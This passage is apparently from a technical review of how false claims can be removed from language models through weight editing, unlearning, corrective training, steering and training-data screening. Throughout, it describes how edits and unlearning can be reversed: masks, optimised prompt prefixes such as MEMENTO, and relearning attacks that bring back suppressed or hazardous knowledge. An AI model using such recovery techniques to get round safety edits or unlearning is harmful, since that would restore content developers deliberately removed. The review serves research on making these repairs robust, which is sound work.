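Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and they conclude that edits need the masked weights. That conclusion is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. The mask also blocks part of every update, so a comparison with a random mask of the same size is needed to see how much of the drop is due to these particular weights.

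### A stronger signal in the later layers

To explain the result, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited with ROME added 4.55 to the new answer, compared with a baseline of 0.13. Later attention layers also added much more than usual, while the contributions of later MLP layers changed little. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew modestly, but attention's contribution rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these surges in both models.

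They call the effect *overattention*. In their account, the edit writes an amplified signal into the residual stream, later attention heads respond to it disproportionately, and the model no longer gives the original answer. The signal is strong. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers an average probability of 87%.

This fits what Geva and colleagues found in unedited models, where attention heads carry an answer from the subject's name to the last word. An edit may use the same route with a stronger signal. But "overattention" goes slightly beyond what was measured. A head's output depends both on how strongly it attends to a position and on the vector it copies, so a larger vector at "knuckles" could raise the head's contribution even if its attention stayed the same. Holmov and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who did find excessive attention to edited subjects, so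 both effects may occur.

The Llama evidence is harder to interpret. The edits almost always changed the model's top prediction, yet the average probability was only about 0.002% for the original answers before editing and about 0.02% for the new ones afterwards. The answers may have been scored in a form that the model doesn't normally write, for example without the space before a word.

### What the recovery shows

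Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress knowledge without overwriting it. The recovered answers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because ROME edits only one layer. Suppose the other layers together add 3 to the score of "arthritis", and the edit adds 6 to the score of "no harm". If a mask cuts the edit's contribution to 2, "arthritis" has the higher score again, even if the edited layer no longer stores the old claim. Recovery therefore shows that the network as a whole can still produce the old answer, but not that the edited layer still stores it.

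An edit is also easy to undo in principle. The edited matrix is the original plus an update, so subtracting the update restores the original model exactly. A cruder method, which set to zero the 30% of weights that had changed most, reversed over 90% of edits.

The mask is more informative because it works on new edits without any record of the updates. Only 18% of the weights it removes are among those that ROME changed most. It removes a much larger share of the weights from a few of the layer's outputs than from the rest. In GPT-2 XL, one of the 1,600 outputs lost 74.6% of its weights, while most kept over 90%. Different edits therefore seem to depend on some of the same outputs.

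If a mask only removed edits, it should leave an unedited model's knowledge intact. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, applied edit-removing masks to unedited models and had another language model judge the answers. Recall changed fairly little in GPT-J, where it fell from 33.0% to between 26.5% and 28.9% depending on the mask, and in Llama 3, where it went from 52.8% to between 48.9% and 53.7%. But in GPT-2 XL it fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, so in that model at least, the masks also remove weights needed for ordinary recall.

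### Recovering the old answer through the prompt

Baser and colleagues developed MEMENTO, a method that leaves the edited weights unchanged and places 16 trainable vectors before the question. These vectors work like word vectors but need not correspond to actual words. For each edited model, the researchers trained one prefix of these vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. The training raised the probability of the original answer, pushed it above the new answer's, and brought the output closer to the original model's.

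Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the top prediction matched the original model's for 80.07% of the test facts. With masks, the match rate averaged about 73%. A prefix trained on one editing method also worked on the others, with an average match rate of about 79%.

Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix of 16 ordinary tokens, which achieved 49.0%. Finding the prefix requires access to the model's weights, but once it is found, anyone could paste it into a chat window.

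These results rebut the objection that removing weights might itself have produced the old answers. But trained prefixes also improved recall in unedited models, raising the average from 35.8% to 55.1% and the share of replies that began with the expected answer from 21.1% to 50.9%. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the prefixes making the model better at answering factual prompts in general.

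The prefix seems to work largely by bypassing the edit. MEMIT's update depends on the key at the last token of the subject, and the prefix changes that key, which reduced the size of the update's output by 64% to 87%. When Baser and colleagues gave the edited and unedited models the same prefix, the cosine similarity between their final activations at the last word was about 0.99, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 without the prefix. With the prefix, the edited model therefore computed almost the same thing as the original.

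This can't be the whole explanation, because the update's output fell by a similar amount for facts that the prefix did not recover. Baser and colleagues say they have not established a causal mechanism, and that recovering an answer does not prove the original knowledge is intact.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Both methods need information about the original model during training. Jiang and colleagues tried to reverse chosen edits using only the edited model. Their method uses a *singular value decomposition* to split an edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. Youssef and colleagues had found that edits are concentrated in the largest of these matrices, so deleting the largest ones undoes all the edits at once. Jiang and colleagues instead shrink individual entries within those matrices. They use the model with all edits undone as a rough guide to what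 the original model would have output about the chosen facts.

In one test, researchers made 100 edits to each model and tried to reverse 50 of them. With ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, reversal raised the share of those 50 facts whose next token matched the original model's from 21% to 96%, and 74% of the other edits kept their output. With AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3, the next token matched for only 50% of those facts, and 57% of the other edits kept their output. Editing the 50 facts back with AlphaEdit restored them about as well, and on CounterFact it preserved more of the other edits.

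The results suggest that different edits leave partly separable traces in the weights. Removing one edit's trace can bring back the earlier output, even without a copy of the original model. If the edit corrected a false claim, the earlier output would be that claim.

### Failures in the edited model's answers

Other evidence comes from asking edited models about related facts. If an edit made Lyon the capital of France, a consistent model would also answer that the Rhône runs through the French capital. Holmov and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Cohen and colleagues (2024), in which edits do not produce these *ripple effects*. MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues (2023), tests edits with questions that require a chain of facts.

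Holmov and colleagues attribute these failures to suppression, in which the edit blocks retrieval of one fact but leaves related facts unchanged. A simpler possibility is that the model learned the related facts separately. For example, it may have learned from travel guides that the Seine runs through the French capital, and completely erasing the link between France and Paris would not change that sentence. Failed ripple effects are therefore weak evidence that the old claim is hidden. They still matter a great deal for a repair, because a model that has learned that pianists should never crack their knuckles may still give this advice after an edit to "Cracking your knuckles causes".

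An edited model's return to its old answer is more direct evidence that the edit hid the claim instead of erasing it. Xie and colleagues (2025) studied edited models that return to their original answers under carefully crafted prompts, a failure they call *superficial editing*. If the prompts don't supply the old answer, the model must still be able to produce it. According to Holmov and colleagues' summary, Xie and colleagues traced the failure to the residual stream at the subject's last token in earlier layers and to certain attention heads in later ones. Baser and colleagues also describe an earlier method of theirs that recovers old answers by splitting the question into tokens in unusual ways.

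The first word of the old answer may sometimes be enough to make an edited model return to it. Jiang and colleagues started edited models' answers with the first token of the original model's answer, then let them continue for up to ten tokens. On average, between 37% and 57% of the following tokens matched the original model's continuation, depending on the model and editing method. The first token is a strong hint, so some of this agreement would occur even if the edited model kept no memory of the old answer.

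### The shortcut argument

An edit might also fail to teach the new claim, whether or not it erases the old one. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues compare editing with an *adversarial attack*, in which a little noise exploits a shortcut in an image classifier and makes it label a panda as a gibbon, even though the picture still looks like a panda. Editing methods likewise search for a small change that makes the model produce a chosen word. The editor never specifies when the model should not output that word, so nothing in the search requires the model to use the rest of the sentence.

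Liu and colleagues' tests with negated edits and prompts support this argument, but the results depend on the dataset. On one version of CounterFact, Llama 3 models edited with MEMIT gave the edited word in 98.2% of tests when both the edit and the test were affirmative, 69.4% when only the test was negative, and 81.5% when only the edit was negative. On another dataset, WikiCounterFact, the edited word appeared after an affirmative edit in only 6.2% of negative tests with MEMIT, and in 4% to 8% across all nine methods. The failure on negated questions is less general than the paper claims. Even on WikiCounterFact, though, after a negative MEMIT edit, the model asserted the word it was supposed to deny in 43.6% of affirmative tests.

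Liu and colleagues' true-or-false test gives more evidence about whether the old claim survives. After MEMIT edits on the first dataset, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer in 93.4% of direct tests but labelled the same statement true in only 37.3% of cases. For Llama 3, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. The researchers left out statements that a model labelled true both before and after the edit, and those it had labelled neither true nor false beforehand. A model can give the new answer and still reject it in a true-or-false test. The old belief may have survived, or the edit may have erased it without connecting the new answer to whatever the model uses to judge statements.

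### When hiding a claim may be enough

Whether the old claim survives may not matter to most users. Someone who asks a chatbot about knuckles is only misled if the false claim appears in the answer. Users don't prune the model's weights, and they are very unlikely to type an optimised string of 16 tokens by accident. Anyone who wants to read the misconception can find it on the web, whereas a single determined person who recovers a private address or instructions for a weapon can do harm. On this view, an editor should measure how often the old claim returns in normal use rather than whether a laboratory can recover it.

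That is a reasonable defence if normal use doesn't weaken the edit. MEMENTO weakened edits by changing the subject's key, and ordinary text before a question also changes the key, though probably less. ROME averages the key over short random texts, which may not be enough for the edit to hold when a question comes at the end of a long conversation about joint pain. A tester could ask about knuckles at the end of several such conversations and check whether the model says "arthritis" again.

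The defence is weaker for tasks that depend on the claim. If the model's output states that knuckle cracking does no harm, but the model still generates a hand-care programme built around preventing it, the programme misleads the user without stating the false claim.

### Correcting a falsehood instead of inserting one

Most of these experiments use CounterFact edits, which replace a true answer with a false one, the opposite of a correction. Liu and colleagues describe their edit to Danielle Darrieux's native language as correcting the "incorrect" answer "French", although that answer was right. When a mask or prefix undoes such an edit, it brings back a true fact that the model had probably read in many forms, whereas undoing a real correction would bring back a false claim.

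Some of the findings should apply both to edits that correct false claims and to edits that insert them, because ROME and MEMIT make no use of whether an answer is true. Both methods leave the other layers unchanged, and removing the update restores whatever the model said before. A developer who used a general mask to remove malicious edits from a model would also undo its corrections, which is why Jiang and colleagues wanted to reverse edits selectively.

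The recovery rates may not carry over to edits that correct a false claim. In the earlier example, the unedited layers added 3 to "arthritis" and nothing to "no harm", so cutting the edit's contribution from 6 to 2 brought "arthritis" back. But the training data usually includes accurate pages about knuckles too. If the unedited layers also add 2 to "no harm", the correct answer still wins by 4 to 3 after the same cut. Ripple effects may also be easier to get right, because the model may already have learned some consequences of the truth, whereas its training data contains almost nothing that treats Lyon as the capital of France. But a misconception repeated on thousands of pages may have more support in the unedited layers than a typical CounterFact fact, so it may return more easily. These points are all inferred from how the methods work.

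Jiang and colleagues also tested edits on zsRE. These would be a closer match to correcting a false claim if they inserted correct answers, as the zsRE edits in the earlier MEMIT experiments did, but it isn't clear that they do. In one printed example, an edited Llama 3 model places Kolobar Nunatak, an Antarctic peak, in Africa.

A direct test would start by training a falsehood into a model. Tian and Rizoiu did this with capital cities, but they corrected the models through further training rather than by editing chosen weights. Researchers could instead train one model on false documents and a matched control on true ones, then correct the first with MEMIT. If the corrected model passed the audit, they could apply a prefix trained on unrelated edits and see whether the falsehood returned. They would need to apply the same prefix to the control, because if both models then stated the falsehood,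 the result would not show that the edit had hidden it.

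## Removing a claim by retraining, steering or changing the data

Weight editing changes only a few of a model's matrices. A developer who wants a more thorough repair can train the whole model further, either to state the truth or to stop stating the falsehood. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's activations while it writes an answer. Changing the training data can keep the next model from learning the claim.

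### Training on the truth

*Corrective training* trains the model further on text that states the truth. It requires accurate documents and access to the weights or a fine-tuning service.

Further training on text that omits a false claim is not enough to remove it. Tian and Rizoiu trained two small models on false capitals, then on background text for four times as long. One model still gave the false capital in 13 of 24 direct answers, and the other in 12. Training on the true capitals removed these false answers by the first check.

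The correction took little training. One model with 1.5 billion weights had been trained on 1,000 false statements about each capital alongside 465 true ones. After about 500,000 tokens of corrective training, it ranked the true capital higher in all 165 comparisons across three runs. A Llama model with eight billion weights and a Gemma model with nine billion described all 12 capitals correctly after 128,000 tokens. The correction lasted through another 512,000 tokens of text that didn't mention the capitals, though each of these two models had only one run.

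A claim that needs explaining may take more text to remove than a short fact such as a capital. The closest guide is the number of documents needed to implant a false claim. Slocum and colleagues found that implanting one usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and more for implausible claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen model on 40 false facts at once. The rate of belief rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

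Repeating a smaller set of documents can reduce the number that need to be written. Slocum and colleagues found that this worked well for plausible claims when the number of training steps was fixed. But for one egregious claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced the belief expressed in open-ended answers from 80% to 50%. The truth about knuckles may be implausible to a model that has learned the opposite, so a large and varied set is safer.

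Correction can also fix a model's answers without removing all the effects of the false claim. In Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models, the true capital's median lead over the false one was 4.5 to 5.1 units of log-probability across runs. Models that had never seen the false capitals had leads of 12.9 to 16.8 after the same training. When told to use the false capital in the guessing game, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, and the others did so on 72. In the experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, correction restored the direct answers but turned most of the game decisions from right to wrong.

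Practice on other tasks did not teach a Gemma model to use true statements reliably in related decisions. Tian and Rizoiu showed it each true statement 32 times in training, with or without 256 invented practice examples. Either way, it then answered at least 47 of 48 factual questions correctly. But it got both the fact and every version of a related decision right in only 7 of 24 cases without the practice and 3 of 24 with it. Models trained only on true statements failed in similar ways, so the narrow training probably caused much of the failure.

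Training on accurate documents may keep a model from repeating a false story but not teach it the full true one. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on bushfire passages with the correct number and the correct legal wording, none of the 12 answers claimed arson arrests, but only one gave the full correct account.

### Training a model to forget

*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the text to forget. *Gradient difference* adds a second term to protect other knowledge:

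total loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

Training lowers this total, and α sets the weight of the text to keep. The first term has no lower limit. If the probability of "arthritis" has already fallen to 1%, pushing it down to 0.01% lowers the first term by another 4.6. Users would hardly notice the difference, and the model may lose other abilities in the process. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead used a penalty based on log(1 − *p*), which changes by only about 0.01 over the same range, and reports that it was more stable and had fewer side effects.

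Unlearning a false claim corrects a model only if the model already gives the truth a higher probability than the other remaining answers. Suppose a model gives the false answer "arthritis" a probability of 0.7, the correct answer "no harm" 0.2 and other wrong answers 0.1. If unlearning removes "arthritis" and the remaining answers keep their proportions, "no harm" rises to 0.67. If "no harm" had started at 0.02 and the other wrong answers at 0.28, it would reach only 0.07.

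Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether unlearning removes a fact from a model's weights or only hides it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained the model on some of them, and checked whether the others returned. Learning the year of one event should not reveal the year of another, so any fact that returns without being in the retraining data must still have been in the weights.

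They tested an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model on dates of twentieth-century events, general academic questions, and questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks. Each set had five groups of 157 questions. After unlearning all five, they retrained on four and tested on the fifth. They compared gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disturbs the activations in some layers when the model reads text it should forget. In the main comparison, they limited the loss of accuracy on other knowledge to 5%. Their measure was

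recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. The questions had four options, so guessing would keep the rate above zero even if the facts were gone, but a rate this high shows that most of the information survived. Training on wrong answers, the method most like replacing one claim with another, lowered accuracy the least before retraining.

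The results differed for invented birthdays the model had learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the first two methods seem to have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse, but they tested only one such set of facts.

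Most experiments on false claims implant the claim in an already trained model. Such a claim may be much easier to remove than a misconception the model learned in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden facts. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them, which cut accuracy from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test could still miss facts hidden separately, each in a different part of the network.

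### Choosing which layers to train

Guo and colleagues asked whether training only the layers that look up a fact would remove it more thoroughly. They trained probes on every layer to predict athletes' sports, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, because these layers add the sport to the athlete's vector. They then trained three models with seven to nine billion weights to give a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes, updating only those layers.

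Using a version of Deeb and Roger's test, the researchers retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes. When the edits had been made to the lookup layers, about 20% of the removed information about the other half returned, compared with up to 63% when the layers had been chosen by causal tracing. Edits to the lookup layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. After edits based on causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers.

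Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues agree, but argue that finding the lookup step can still help. Their evidence from relearning comes only from the experiment on athletes' sports. On CounterFact, retraining did not bring back the removed facts under any method, so the test could not distinguish the methods. The sports experiment replaced true answers with false ones. An athlete's sport also has only a few possible values, so a probe can locate it more easily than a story about arsonists.

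### When forgotten claims return

Models also recover unlearned information when nobody is trying to restore it. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data could restore performance on the removed material almost to its original level. Rewording a question, or giving five examples first, could raise accuracy on that material more than tenfold.

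Studies disagree about which data restore forgotten knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few related examples restored it completely, while irrelevant ones did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless data without any of the forgotten material could restore it, and identifies syntax as the cause. If so, unrelated text might restore a claim when its sentences have the same form as the claim. A developer who has corrected the knuckle claim should therefore repeat the audit after later updates, especially those with many short health questions.

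A model may also relearn little because it has stopped working properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 unlearned versions of a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after retraining. Some others regained little, but their general behaviour had collapsed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much else.

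Newer methods have made some progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to models that had forgotten roughly equal amounts, and its added training step reduced how much of the forgotten material returned. *BLADE* (2026) scored best in a test of forgetting facts about fictional authors, but did worse after fine-tuning on those facts. Because that fine-tuning teaches the facts again, the decline doesn't show that they had remained in the weights.

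Much of this research concerns hazardous or private knowledge, where a refusal or a blank answer counts as success. With an ordinary falsehood, the model should give the correct answer and still be able to explain that many people believe the myth. The false claim is also scattered over many pages and mixed with denials, so there is no separate set of texts to forget. Unlearning every page about knuckle cracking and arthritis would remove the correction along with the error.

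Deeb and Roger's test could still be useful for false claims. Researchers could correct 100 unrelated misconceptions in a model, retrain it on the false versions of 80, and see whether the other 20 return. The retraining might teach the model to give popular wrong answers in general, so they would also need to retrain a control model that had never learned any of the 100 in the same way.

### Steering the model while it answers

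*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations each time it runs. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it to make models more truthful. They formed 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from TruthfulQA, labelled true or false, and trained a separate probe on each attention head of a seven-billion-weight LLaMA model. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. They selected the most accurate heads and changed their output at every new token:

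new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the chosen strength. If θ is (0.6, 0.8), σ is 0.5 and α is 10, the program adds (3, 4) to the head's output, whatever the question is about.

This steering raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The gain is mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and the steering directions came from the same benchmark used for the test. Improvements on three other benchmarks were smaller. Stronger steering also made the answers less helpful, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

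*REAL* (2025) found that the original method failed on the newer models Qwen and Llama 3.1, probably because their attention heads share some of their calculations. Choosing the heads differently restored the gains. The method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model's combined score for truthful and informative answers by about 17%, and over 96% of its answers were still informative. But *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found the older trade-off in a Llama 2 chat model, whose answers became less informative as steering grew stronger.

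Steering can also change behaviour it wasn't aimed at. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two ways of steering a Llama 3.1 model away from one type of hallucination. One also reduced another type, while the other made it worse. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering direction into changes to the model's weights. It reports more truthful preferences than competing methods at similar performance in maths, code and common sense. Its measure compares one true answer with one false one, so it doesn't show what the models would write.

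In the broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. No method that changed activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. One method raised the score for expressing the target concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 but made other abilities worse. The targets were general concepts rather than truth, so the results are only indirect evidence about correcting falsehoods.

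None of these steering studies tested whether a chosen false claim disappears. If the model represents the arthritis claim as true, steering could strengthen it.

A prompt can supply the missing fact. In a pilot with one model, Tian and Rizoiu put the true capital in the prompt, and correct decisions rose from 43 of 55 to all 55. An irrelevant fact had almost no effect. When they gave the bushfire models the correct legal categories, none of 12 answers claimed arson arrests, although three still had the wrong number of charges. The correction has to be in the prompt every time, but it is easy to check and leaves the weights unchanged.

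### Screening the training text

The most thorough way to keep a model from learning a false claim is to remove the claim from the data before training. Deeb and Roger call it impractical to repair an existing model by filtering its data and repeating pretraining, but a developer about to train a new model would not need the extra pretraining run.

An imperfect filter can still help. Suppose 70 pages support the knuckle claim and 30 deny it. If a filter removes 90% of the false pages and 10% of the accurate ones, 7 false pages and 27 accurate ones remain. A model that reproduces these proportions would give "arthritis" a probability of 21% instead of 70%. If the filter removed only half of the false pages, the probability would be 56%. For a rare claim, reducing 100 copies to 10 could matter more, since that was roughly the range in which Lu and Zhang's small models learned invented facts.

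The hard part of filtering out a false claim is recognising it. Churina and colleagues point out that existing filters target spam, toxic language and other obvious problems, not plausible statements that contradict known facts. A filter also has to distinguish pages that assert the claim from pages that correct it.

Alber and colleagues' *knowledge graph*, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease, offers one way to do this in medicine. They used it to check medical statements in a model's output, but a developer could apply the same check to training documents. It would work best for short statements of relationships that the database covers. A missing entry could make a true statement look false, and a graph of drugs and diseases couldn't be used to check claims about bushfires.

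Researchers have tested filtering more on hazardous knowledge than on false claims. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before pretraining and found that the resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the material. It was acceptable for their filter to discard harmless pages on the subject, but a filter for a popular misconception needs to keep such pages because they may contain the correction.

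It isn't always clear whether to delete a false document or correct it. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, both corrected posts and neutral text mostly prevented the arson claim. But in written accounts, models trained on corrected posts gave the wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, compared with 17 for models trained on false posts and only 2 for those trained on neutral text. The corrected posts led models to mention charges but didn't teach them the right number. But when asked directly about the number, models trained on corrected posts made fewer threshold errors than those trained on neutral text.

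### Keeping suspect knowledge removable

A developer who is unsure about some documents could train on them in a way that makes their effects removable. *Gradient routing*, introduced by Cloud and colleagues in 2024, reserves part of the network for chosen material. When the model trains on a document labelled as that material, the method blocks updates to the other weights, so the reserved weights learn most of the content. Deleting those weights afterwards should remove that knowledge. Later variants such as selective gradient masking use the same principle.

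The method has to start before the model learns the claim, so it can't repair an existing model. It also suits a separate subject, such as virology, better than a single disputed sentence. If unlabelled pages repeat the knuckle claim, the ordinary weights may learn it too. Deleting the reserved weights could also remove accurate information learned from the same documents as the claim.

Mo and colleagues used source tags for a weaker form of control. They trained models to refuse a question when the prompt contained a special marker and the tag of the dataset the question came from. The models refused nearly every time with the matching tag and almost never with other tags. A developer can use this to block a suspect dataset quickly, but the claim stays in the model, which refuses instead of giving a correct answer.

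| Remedy | What it requires | What it changes | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective training | Accurate documents; access to weights or fine-tuning | Potentially all weights | Direct questions, decisions, and further training without the facts |
| Unlearning | Texts to forget and texts to keep; access to weights | All or selected weights | Retraining on some removed facts and testing others |
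| Steering | Labelled statements; access to activations for every answer | Activations only | Truthfulness scores and tests of other abilities |
| Screening | Training text, a way to recognise the claim, and a new training run | What the next model reads | Comparing models trained on different versions of the text |
| Removable weights | Labelled documents and a special training run | Where the model stores chosen material | Deleting the reserved weights and testing what remains |

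### Choosing a remedy

If an audit confirms that an open model has learned the wrong birthplace for a scientist, the easiest fix is to put the right one in the prompt, provided the developer controls every prompt. Otherwise, a single weight edit is worth trying, since editing methods are designed for facts of this form. Corrective training is a better choice if the model has learned the error as part of a longer story. The training documents should state the fact in both directions and in varied wording, and should be mixed with ordinary text to limit damage to other abilities. The developer should keep the original weights and test the repaired model on decisions that depend on the fact as well as on direct questions.

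If a developer finds hundreds of pages before training that falsely claim police arrested 180 arsonists, the best choice is usually to remove them and any reworded copies, while keeping accurate reports. If the subject matters, the developer can add further accurate reports that give both the number and the legal wording. Training small models with and without the suspect pages would help show whether the filter worked, though a claim too rare for a small model to learn might still affect a larger one. For pages of uncertain accuracy, source tags would at least let the developer block the whole group later.

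The claim that cracking your knuckles is harmful is too common to remove reliably with one deletion or edit. The developer should first check whether the model already represents the correct answer, that it does no harm, as true. If it does, training the model to answer plain questions about misconceptions correctly may be enough, and the developer could also test steering. If it doesn't, the model needs training on many accurate documents that explain the evidence, give sensible advice and cover the contexts where the myth is common, such as forum discussions. For the next model, the developer can filter out pages that assert the myth and keep those that discuss or deny it. Where experts disagree about a claim, the documents should describe the disagreement, because training the model to state one side confidently could replace one false claim with another.
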